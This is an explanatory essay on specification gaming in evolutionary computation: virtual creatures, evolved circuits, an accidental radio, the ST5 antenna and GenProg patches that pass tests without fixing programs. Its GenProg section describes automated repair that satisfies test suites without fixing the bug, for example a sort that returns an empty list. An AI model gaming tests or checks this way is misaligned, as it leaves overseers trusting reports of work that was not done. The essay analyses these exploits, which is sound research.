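In 1994 Karl Sims, of the computer maker Thinking Machines, evolved animated creatures made of jointed blocks, which are still among the best-known products of digital evolution. His algorithm evolved each creature's body together with the controller that moved it, which gave the search far more freedom than tuning the gait of a robot with a fixed body. Many of the creatures swam or crawled convincingly. In early runs, however, the ones that scored well for walking were tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking.

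### Bodies and controllers in one genotype

Sims's genotype was a graph of nodes joined by arrows. Each node described one rigid block, including its dimensions and the type of joint that linked it to its parent. Each arrow set the next block's attachment point, angle and scale. An arrow could lead back to the node it started from, so one "segment" node could produce a snake. Two arrows from a body node to the same leg node produced a pair of legs.

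The controller was part of the same graph. Each node contained a small network of sensors, units that computed functions such as sums and sine waves, and outputs that applied forces at the joint. When the program repeated a block, it also repeated the network inside it, so every leg had its own controller.

Each generation in a typical run had 300 creatures. The program kept the top fifth and filled the other places with their offspring. About 40 per cent of the offspring came from a single parent, 30 per cent from crossover and 30 per cent from grafting part of one parent's graph onto another's. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

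### The speed in a fall

Sims measured a land creature's fitness as its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, they instead evolved to be tall and rigid and toppled over, and some somersaulted to keep moving forward.

A short calculation shows how much speed height can provide. Treat the creature as a uniform tower of height H and mass m that tips over about its foot. Its centre of mass starts H/2 above the ground, so the fall releases energy of mgH/2. All of this goes into rotation at a rate ω, and the tower's moment of inertia about its foot is mH²/3, so at landing

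mgH/2 = ½ · (mH²/3) · ω².

This gives ω = √(3g/H), so the top of the tower hits the ground at ωH = √(3gH). The top of a two-metre tower reaches 7.7 metres per second this way without using any muscles.

By then the motion is straight down, and Sims counted only horizontal speed. By the same equation, the centre of mass moves forward fastest when the tower leans about 48 degrees from upright, at √(gH)/3, or 1.5 metres per second for the two-metre tower. If the foot stays in place, the centre of mass moves H/2 horizontally during the fall. Averaged over ten seconds, that is H/20 per second, or 0.1 metres per second for the same tower.

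That is slow, but most random creatures in a first generation probably do worse. The score also rises with every small increase in height, whereas a walking creature must push with several joints in rhythm before it scores well. The simulator computed speed correctly, but the fitness function was misspecified because it also rewarded speed that did not come from walking.

Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle before scoring began. He first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum height. A tower therefore fell before it was scored, and after that it could move only by using its muscles. Tall bodies were still allowed, but the energy from their initial fall no longer raised their scores.

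In a second set of experiments, two creatures competed for control of a cube. He used the same remedy and also started each creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start farther back. Some creatures still evolved to reach out and fall forward onto the cube. That seems closer to a legitimate lunge, because they had to begin from a settled position.

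Sims mentioned the toppling only briefly at the time, and much of the detail comes from the collection that Lehman and colleagues published 24 years later. The web page for *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims's short film about the project, links to a reel of "bloopers" showing unexpected methods of cheating.

### Two ways to jump without jumping

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague built on Sims's work, using a different simulator, and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the maximum height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that stood still. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm scores 14.5 cm, while a motionless 30 cm tower scores 15 cm.

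Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A static tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block never left the ground. In the next experiments, some extremely tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which swung the foot high into the air.

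A creature with a heavy head needs to supply little energy for this trick. If the head has mass M, the foot has mass m and the pole has length L, swapping the heights of the head and foot releases energy of (M − m)gL. The first fitness function would not have rewarded this somersault, because the creature's centre of gravity sinks, but the second function, which closed the earlier loophole, does.

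Sims had scored jumps by the height of the creature's lowest part. If the program picks the lowest part again at each moment, neither of Krcah's exploits works, because a tower always has its base on the ground and a somersaulting pole has its head there while its foot is in the air. This seems to be a better measure of jumping, but Sims's creatures could still exploit an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air when they touched two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way.

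### Free energy from bad arithmetic

A real tower would also topple, so building physical versions of the early walkers would not have exposed the problem with their score. No real creature could exploit the collision error, however. Sims ran into another evaluator bug of this kind when he evolved swimmers.

A simulator advances time in small steps. Sims's first version used the Euler method, which calculates the forces at the start of each step and treats them as constant until the end. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

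A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. In the plainest form of the Euler method, each step multiplies the total energy of the weight and spring by

1 + (ω·dt)²,

where dt is the length of the step and ω is how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second. The true factor is 1, because a frictionless spring neither gains nor loses energy. If ω·dt is 0.01, the energy takes about 7,000 steps to double. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, it takes only 70. A swimming creature is more complicated than a spring, but the example shows why rapid twitching could pay when slow paddling did not.

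Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates the error and adjusts the step length accordingly. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, or even rounding errors, and called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

### How a coarse time step becomes propulsion

Nick Cheney's soft robots exploited the length of the simulation's time step. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes robots built from small cubes called voxels, usually on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Some voxels acted as muscles, swelling and shrinking by 20 per cent in a regular cycle, and others were passive tissue, either soft or stiff. Each run evolved 30 robots for 1,000 generations and scored each robot by how far its centre of mass moved over ten muscle cycles.

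*Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes the simulator, which treats voxels as masses joined by elastic beams. Its time step must stay below 1/(2πω), where ω is the highest natural frequency of any link. A very stiff floor would have required tiny steps, so Hiller and Lipson made the floor only as stiff as the voxel touching it. This "allows significant floor penetration in some cases", which they accepted because the behaviour still looked right.

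In Cheney's project, the simulator also used the number of voxels to estimate how finely it needed to simulate a robot, and it gave bodies with fewer voxels longer time steps. Robots evolved to have only a few voxels and vibrated quickly across the ground.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out gravity and damping. A voxel at floor level is moving down at 1 metre per second. The floor acts as a spring whose stiffness divided by the voxel's mass is 22,500 per second squared, and the time step is 10 milliseconds.

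1. At the start of the step the voxel is not yet below the floor, so the simulator applies no floor force. It moves the voxel down by a full 10 mm. A real floor would have slowed it all the way.
2. The simulator now detects the overlap and pushes up in proportion to the depth. It keeps up that push for a whole step, even if the voxel leaves the floor sooner.
3. The push changes the voxel's velocity by 22,500 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2.25 metres per second, from 1 downward to 1.25 upward.
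4. The voxel leaves the floor with 56 per cent more kinetic energy than it had on arrival.

With a step of 1 millisecond, the voxel sinks only 1 mm before the floor starts to push back. The simulator recalculates the force about twenty times during the bounce, and the voxel leaves at almost exactly 1 metre per second. Hiller and Lipson's rule limits the step to 1.06 milliseconds here, so it would allow this step but not the longer one.

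Not every bounce simulated with a coarse time step gains energy. If the voxel starts the step slightly above the floor, it may leave the floor more slowly than it hit it. Selection favours bodies whose size and rhythm produce the bounces that gain energy. The floor pushes only upward, so a symmetrical robot would hop on the spot. The sideways drift presumably came from lopsided bodies, which tilt when the floor pushes one side harder than the other.

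### What patching achieved

Cheney's group increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The robots in *Unshackling Evolution* move by bounding, inching along like caterpillars and flapping wing-like limbs. Sims's fixes also worked, and his later land creatures crawled, hopped or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. He used "walking" to mean any movement over land, so the rocking gait was surprising but valid.

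However, a fix for one system does not always work in another. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine in 1999 and early 2000. Some of their swimmers gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. Sims had dealt with this by giving more weight to speed late in the test, but when Taylor and Massey tried similar scoring, populations still often got stuck on one-push swimmers. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without taking them anywhere. Some creatures moved so violently that the physics engine's calculations broke down and their parts flew apart, so Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped the test of any creature that caused too many.

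Taylor and Massey thought careful enough scoring could presumably exclude all the unwanted behaviour. But they also saw that this would defeat part of the purpose, because they had wanted to describe a behaviour in general terms and leave the details to the search. Simple fitness functions still produced good swimmers in some runs.

### Designs that leave the simulator

Building a physical version of a design tests the simulator's physics as well as the score. Solutions found in simulation often perform worse in the physical world, a loss researchers call the reality gap. Ways to narrow it include randomly varying friction and mass during training.

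In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) designed robots assembled from self-contained legs. To choose each robot's starting pose, they let the simulated body settle under gravity before scoring it, much as Sims did. They found three body plans with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search that is not evolutionary, and built them. All three robots could walk outdoors on grass, gravel, sand and mud.

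An evolved robot can perform much worse in reality than in simulation and still be useful. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, used an evolution strategy to design robot hands of almost any shape, and printed some of the best. One with two working fingers turned objects at 3.66 radians per second in simulation and 1.39 in reality. The physical tests used objects that were new to the robot, so the simulator's errors may not explain the whole drop. The hand was still almost twice as fast as the best earlier design from an automated search. A four-fingered hand turned real cubes faster, at 1.78 radians per second, but failed with every other object. Guo and colleagues ran the evolution entirely in simulation, because evolving physical robots is too expensive for all but the simplest designs.

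In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents designed small robots from standard parts to cross obstacles such as walls, gaps and ropes. The researchers built the first 15 designs that passed in simulation, and none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, gears came out of mesh and joints pulled apart. One kind of pin resisted turning with less than a fifth of the assumed torque. These failures need not all be exploits, since a design can depend on a wrong friction value even if the search didn't favour it for that reason.

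An agent then corrected the simulator using bench measurements and videos of the failed runs. Sixty-six per cent of the later designs that passed in the corrected simulator also crossed the real course. The share was 73 per cent at the two easier levels, and it rose to 93 per cent after the agents saw videos of their robots failing and redesigned the robots. A genetic algorithm given the same 30 simulations per task passed none of the tasks even in simulation, but 30 is very few for evolution. Sims's runs tested up to 30,000 creatures.

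## Evolved hardware: a tone detector, an accidental radio and a space antenna

An evolutionary algorithm that tests every candidate on a physical device needs no simulator. This rules out exploits of simulated physics, such as gaining energy from a coarse time step. But anything in the laboratory that affects the measurement becomes part of the evaluator, including the temperature, nearby equipment and the quirks of one chip. Two experiments at the University of Sussex illustrate this. A third project, at NASA, evolved an antenna in simulation and tested it physically before sending it into space.

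### A tone detector without a clock

Adrian Thompson of Sussex evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first such experiment. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can compute a simple logical function and pass signals to its four neighbours, and bits in the chip's memory set which function it computes and where its signals go. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. No string could damage the chip, so the algorithm could load any of them.

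The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A digital designer would count clock ticks during each wave, but Thompson supplied no clock or external timing components. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 billionths of a second, while the waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, which is at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible with 100 cells.

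The first population was 50 random strings. Each generation kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others from parents chosen by rank, so that the best string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover happened with a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

To score a string, the program reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. If i is the integrator's reading for a tone,

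fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · Σ i (1 kHz tones) − k₂ · Σ i (10 kHz tones) |.

The score is high when the average outputs for the two tones are far apart. The formula takes the absolute value, so either tone can give the higher output.

Thompson chose the constants, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973, so that a useless circuit that just copies its input would score zero. Such a circuit's output is high half the time at either frequency, so it should have scored zero without any correction. To judge by the constants, however, the integrator read about 0.7 per cent more for a copied 1 kHz wave than for a copied 10 kHz wave. With both constants set to 1, this measuring error rewarded the copying circuits, and the search got stuck on them.

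The score also had to give partial credit. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 0 from a 1, and the search failed. He then measured the voltage itself, so even very small improvements raised the score.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with strange waveforms in between that no digital designer would have allowed. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to about generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, with about 250,000 tests at five seconds each.

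### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then worked out which parts of the final circuit mattered. He first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output and removed everything else from the diagram, which left about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program clamped randomly chosen cells, fixing their output at 0 or 1. It released a cell if the score dropped and otherwise left it clamped. Some clamps did too little damage for the program to detect, but the damage added up, so Thompson checked those by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

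The circuit needed only 32 cells. A few of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson clamped them. Clamping one such cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as an occasional unwanted pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one in the bottom right severely degraded performance, although nothing used the output of its function. Two active connections also passed through that cell. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

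He later studied the mechanism with his colleague Paul Layzell. They found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and that its new value depended on how long the input had just been high. That time is 500 millionths of a second for the 1 kHz tone and 50 millionths for the 10 kHz tone. The output settled on the right value within 200 billionths of a second of the fall.

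They could find no activity in the circuit while the input was high. Its feedback loops settled into fixed states within about 20 billionths of a second, and its power consumption dropped to the resting level. Some physical property of the chip must still have been changing, because when the input fell, one part of the circuit began to oscillate in a way that depended on how long the input had been high. The rest of the circuit turned the differences in oscillation into a steady output.

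Thompson and Layzell ruled out several explanations, including heating and brief pulses circulating unnoticed. The circuit did not work in a digital simulation or when rebuilt from separate chips. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, still describe this as only a possibility.

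The unconnected cells seem to fine-tune the delays of signals whose timing is critical. They all lie on or beside the path of those signals, and changing the delays on that path in a simulation had a similar effect to clamping the cells.

### Temperature, location and retelling

During the run, the temperature of the chip's case was 31 °C, give or take about 5 degrees. At that temperature the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, a good margin for telling the 10 kHz tone from the 1 kHz tone. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 for a small part of the time when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit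 worked perfectly only across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance in the new region. When Thompson moved the new population back, the same thing happened. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model when he and Layzell tried it later.

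Dharna, Lu and colleagues note in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, that stories like this one mostly circulate as informal anecdotes. The tone detector is better documented than most, but some retellings exaggerate it. In the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) wrote that five cells had no route to the output and that the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected them. Thompson reported that clamping some of these cells made the circuit perform only slightly worse. Davidson also counted the five in addition to the 32 necessary cells, but Thompson's total seems to include them.

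Davidson also claimed that a human designer would have needed more than ten times as many components. Thompson more cautiously thought it reasonable to say that the circuit used significantly less silicon than a human design would, but admitted that a genius designer could always prove him wrong.

The circuit was a valid and surprising solution but not yet a useful product, because it needed a temperature-controlled room and its own particular patch of silicon, so it was no longer cheap.

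### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell wanted better access to the insides of evolved circuits. Test equipment can reach only a small part of an FPGA, and the researcher cannot choose what its cells are made of (Layzell, 1998, *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*). His motherboard was a matrix of about 1,500 electronic switches (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*), with sockets for whatever components an experiment needed. The genotype determined which switches were on.

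In one experiment, Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he left them out. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so when he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of true oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

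The fitness function that Bird and Layzell report has three parts: the amplitude a, the steadiness of the frequency, and how close the average frequency f is to the target. For frequencies above 60 Hz,

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample. Below 60 Hz the score is just a. Mains electricity in Britain hums at 50 Hz, so this limit prevented a circuit from getting credit for picking up the hum. Layzell had therefore foreseen one kind of interference.

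The constant k converts frequency to volts, and the equipment was set so that 25 kHz corresponded to 3 volts. A perfectly steady 25 kHz signal therefore scores 3 for its frequency. If the amplitude is also in volts, a 20-millivolt signal scores 3.02 in total and a 100-millivolt signal scores 3.10, so strength makes little difference once the frequency is right.

After loading each circuit, the program waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 samples, one every tenth of a millisecond. The samples covered only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal that drifted over longer periods could still look steady.

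Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with a frequency within 1 per cent of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved in hardware to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits scored well even though their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and that the waves were stable enough for 2 milliseconds at a time to earn a good score.

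A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The printed tracks on the motherboard could serve as the aerial, and they led to a switch that was turned off, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also responded to people. The output voltage rose when someone put a hand near the board, and fell again if that person was electrically grounded. This supports the idea that the input was very sensitive, but it doesn't prove where the signal came from. Bird and Layzell mention no test with the computers switched off, and they write that it "seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

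The radios were exploits for anyone who wanted an oscillator. The instruments measured the signals correctly, so the main fault was misspecified fitness, which rewarded a signal of the right frequency whatever its source. The reward for amplitude made this worse by favouring amplifiers from the beginning, but the search needed it to get started. Thompson had faced a similar problem, because the strict test that would have rejected useless circuits also rejected the early steps towards useful ones.

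Even the true oscillators depended on their particular components and surroundings. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, probably because of a tiny disturbance in the power supply. They worked again when the program reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the program set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and failed when Layzell unplugged it.

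Bird and Layzell were more pleased than disappointed by the radio. They were interested in how new senses evolve, and they argue that a simulation cannot produce one because the programmer has to list in advance every way the environment can affect the device. A simulation of Layzell's experiment would have contained transistors but no radio waves from computers. They knew of only one earlier machine that had built its own sensor. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask grew threads of iron in a dish of ferrous sulphate and gave the dish more current when it responded to sound. After about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

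Pask deliberately rewarded his dish for becoming sensitive to sound, while Layzell's circuits became radios by accident. The radio may be a valid and surprising finding about how sensors originate, but that doesn't make it a working oscillator.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission sent three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. The mission managers had hired a contractor to design the antennas by conventional methods. A team including Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and Derek Linden tried to evolve one instead.

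Linden, Hornby and colleagues list the original requirements. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide. It needed a gain of at least 0 dBic in every compass direction, at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis. This means its circularly polarised signal had to be at least as strong there as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The requirements also limited the voltage standing wave ratio, which measures how much of the power fed into the antenna is reflected and is 1 when none is. The ratio had to be below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 MHz, which allows less than 1 per cent of the power to be reflected, and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency of about 7,209 MHz.

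The team used two algorithms. One described the antenna as a list of numbers. In the other, the genotype was a small program for building a wire arm. One instruction added a piece of wire, and three others rotated the building direction around the x, y or z axis. The program could branch, like the Lisp trees of genetic programming. The algorithm built one arm, copied it three times at right angles to make a symmetrical four-armed antenna, and tested the result in an electromagnetic simulator.

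The score for the branching designs, which the algorithm tried to make as small as possible, was

F = reflection × gain error × outliers.

The gain error measured how far the gain fell short at 5-degree steps across the required angles, and the outlier term counted the points below the minimum. The reflection term penalized designs heavily if they missed the requirement, less if they met it, and not at all once the ratio fell below 1.1. A design therefore could not keep improving its score by perfecting the electrical match alone.

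Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, report that the best antenna from each algorithm outperformed the contractor's in tests, though the team had earlier called them only comparable. The antennas met the specification, and the team was putting them through the tests required before flight when the specification changed.

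### A new orbit and a new fitness function

Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that the mission had switched to a different launch vehicle, which would put the satellites in a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic at angles between 0 and 40 degrees from its axis.

No antenna with four identical arms could meet this requirement. Only the horizontal part of an arm's current sends a signal straight up, and the opposite arm carries an equal horizontal current in the reverse direction, so the two signals cancel. Every candidate the old genotype could produce had this symmetry, so more evolution would not have helped. Linden and colleagues therefore switched to a single arm. They also banned branches because they had found it difficult to make branching antennas precisely enough.

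The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the signal needed to be equally strong all the way round. The team replaced the outlier term with one that penalised uneven gain, and made the gain error depend on the angle. At most angles the target was 2 dBic, which was 2 decibels above the requirement at the angles that mattered most. The penalty was 1 for each decibel of shortfall between 2 and 0, and 3 for each decibel below 0. For example, a gain of 1 incurred a penalty of 1, and a gain of −1 incurred a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5. At the receiving frequency, this penalty had its full weight at 60 degrees but only a tenth of it at 20 degrees, where the requirement was looser.

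The team modified the software and evolved a new antenna in less than a month. It was a single crooked wire, and Linden and colleagues doubted that an expert would have designed it. Tests in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements. The satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006, carrying the first evolved hardware in space.

Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team also measured them in pairs on a full mock-up of the spacecraft.

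| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, compared with five months for the conventional one, and it needed no separate circuit to adjust the phase of the signal. The mission flew both kinds, so the 80 per cent figure is probably closer than the 93 per cent figure to what the satellites achieved. At least some of the published measurements were made on a different evolved design from the one that flew.

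The ST5 antenna is a valid surprise because its shape was unexpected and independent tests confirmed that it worked. The physical tests mattered because the search ran entirely in a simulator, where a design could have exploited an error in the simulated physics. Building the early designs also showed that branches were difficult to make, which the score had not taken into account.

Some evolved designs are more familiar. Lohn said in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that several algorithms had produced designs that inventors had already patented.

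### Which solutions did the job

| Solution | Where it was scored | Did it do the job? | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone detector | On the chip | Yes | Within about 5 degrees of 31 °C, on the patch of chip where it evolved |
| True oscillators | On the motherboard | Yes | With the original transistors, and for some circuits a steady power supply and a fixed switching order |
| Radios | On the motherboard | No | Needed nearby computers to get a good score |
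| ST5 antenna | In a simulator | Yes | Confirmed in a test chamber and approved for flight |

The Sussex circuits were the only ones scored entirely on real hardware, and they were also the most fragile. A test on real hardware is accurate only for the conditions at the time. The tone detector worked across the ten-degree range of laboratory temperatures during the run, but began to fail outside it. It also performed worse on a different patch of silicon from the one on which it evolved.

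Hornby and colleagues made random changes to each antenna design to imitate manufacturing errors and used the worst resulting score, so a shape that worked only when made perfectly would have scored badly. This probably helped the real antenna perform as predicted. Comparing the antenna with the evolved circuits isn't entirely fair, though, because bent wire is much less sensitive to temperature and stray signals than a circuit of transistors.

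Thompson proposed a similar remedy for his own circuits. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance across all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow the search. He was hopeful but not certain that it would work, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

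### After Xilinx dropped the chip

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, the series Thompson's chip belonged to, shortly after his experiments. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) explains that this was a serious loss because researchers could no longer let an algorithm rewrite a chip's configuration bits directly. Xilinx had published what every bit did in the XC6200, but manufacturers kept the formats of later chips secret and often encrypted them.

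Other researchers have blamed the decline of this kind of work on the difficulty of scaling it up and the time each test takes. Whitley and colleagues think these explanations overlook the loss of the chip. All three could have contributed, since even Thompson's simple task took weeks.

Some groups moved from chips to other materials. New Electronics' *programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* describes work with carbon nanotubes at the University of Durham in 2014, and an earlier suggestion to use liquid crystals. Researchers at the University of Twente used networks of gold nanoparticles, and I-Connect007 reports that artificial evolution could configure one for a computing task in less than an hour.

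Direct evolution on FPGAs became possible again after outsiders reverse-engineered the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, and presented it at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in 2015. Whitley and colleagues first checked whether supposedly identical chips still differed by loading the same hand-designed oscillator onto four of them at room temperature. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. A circuit that relies on exact timing could easily work on one of these chips and fail on another.

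They then evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen rate. A microcontroller counted the pulses for one second, and the score was 1 divided by the difference between the count and the target, so a miss of four pulses scored 0.25 and a miss of one scored 1. After 75 generations the best circuit reached the maximum, but an oscilloscope showed irregular dips in a mostly high voltage instead of even pulses. The fitness function did not reward even spacing. Repeated measurements differed from the target by as much as 100 Hz, so the high score was probably partly luck.

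*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's experiment on an iCE40 and again produced a circuit that could tell the two tones apart. Thompson's success therefore did not depend on a peculiarity of the XC6216, though each evolved circuit may still depend on the individual chip where it evolved.

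## Program repair that passed the tests without fixing the program

Automated program repair searches through small changes to a faulty program and evaluates each one by running the program's test suite, a set of inputs with checks on what the program does with each. In 2009 Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced GenProg, which uses genetic programming to evolve patches for C programs. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs. When other researchers examined the patches in 2015, they found correct patches for only two of the bugs.

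### Evolving a patch

Genetic programming usually starts from random programs. That would not work for a program as complex as a web server, so GenProg starts from the faulty program, which mostly works, and evolves changes to it. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes the version that most later work discusses.

GenProg turns the source code into a syntax tree with numbered statements. A candidate is a list of edits to that tree, such as "replace statement 81 with a copy of statement 44". The list is the genotype and the patched program is the phenotype. An earlier version stored a complete tree for every candidate, but for at least 36 of the 105 bugs, a population of these trees did not fit into the 1.7 gigabytes of memory on each rented machine.

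Mutation adds one edit to the list. It picks a statement and, with equal probability, deletes it, inserts a copy of another statement before it, or replaces it with such a copy. GenProg never writes new code, on the assumption that a programmer who got something wrong in one place has probably got it right in another. At least one test must run the copied statement, and the statement's variables must exist at the new location. These restrictions reduced the share of candidates that failed to compile from 32 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

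A program may have a million lines, so GenProg uses the tests to narrow down where to edit, a step called fault localisation. A statement run only by failing tests gets a weight of 1, one run by both failing and passing tests gets 0.1, and one run by no tests gets 0. A statement's chance of being selected for mutation is proportional to its weight.

Crossover joins two parents' edit lists end to end, then drops each edit with probability one half. Joining the lists in the opposite order produces a second child.

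GenProg computes a candidate's fitness by counting the tests it passes, with double weight for tests that the original program failed. To save time, it scores most candidates on all the tests that the original program failed but only a random tenth of the others. It runs the full suite on candidates that pass every test in this sample. Each run had a population of 40 and stopped when a patch passed every test or after ten generations.

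This score gives little partial credit. Suppose a program passes 100 tests and fails one. It scores 100 without a patch and 102 with a patch that passes every test. A patch that half fixes the bug probably still scores 100. The jump functions are similar, in that the score stops rising just short of the goal. Weimer said in a later lecture, *Automated Program Repair*, that about 99 per cent of candidates had identical test results. A rival tool, RSRepair, used random search instead of evolution and reportedly found patches in fewer tries.

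### 55 repairs for $403

To avoid choosing convenient bugs, Le Goues and colleagues searched the histories of eight open-source programs for changes that made a program pass tests it had previously failed. They found 105 bugs in programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. For each bug, they ran ten repair searches in parallel on computers rented from Amazon.

GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests for 55 of the bugs. The whole experiment cost $403, or $7.32 per success, and a successful search took 96 minutes on average, including about an hour of waiting for a cheap machine. Forty-five of the 55 bugs were in two programs, the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff.

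The paper compares two of the patches with the developers' own fixes. One patch was for a bug in how Python handled the year "70". The developers removed 17 lines of special processing, along with a table and a flag that those lines used. GenProg removed the 17 lines but left the table and flag, which worked but wasted a little memory. Le Goues and colleagues did not inspect all the patches and left a study of their quality to future work.

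### Exploits in small experiments

GenProg's developers already knew that a patch could pass the tests for the wrong reasons. Weimer (2013) described several examples in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, and Lehman and colleagues later included three of them in their collection.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The patched program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. Any programmer would take for granted that the output should contain the same numbers as the input, but the tests did not check this. The fitness function was therefore misspecified, much as it was for the lens 20 metres thick.

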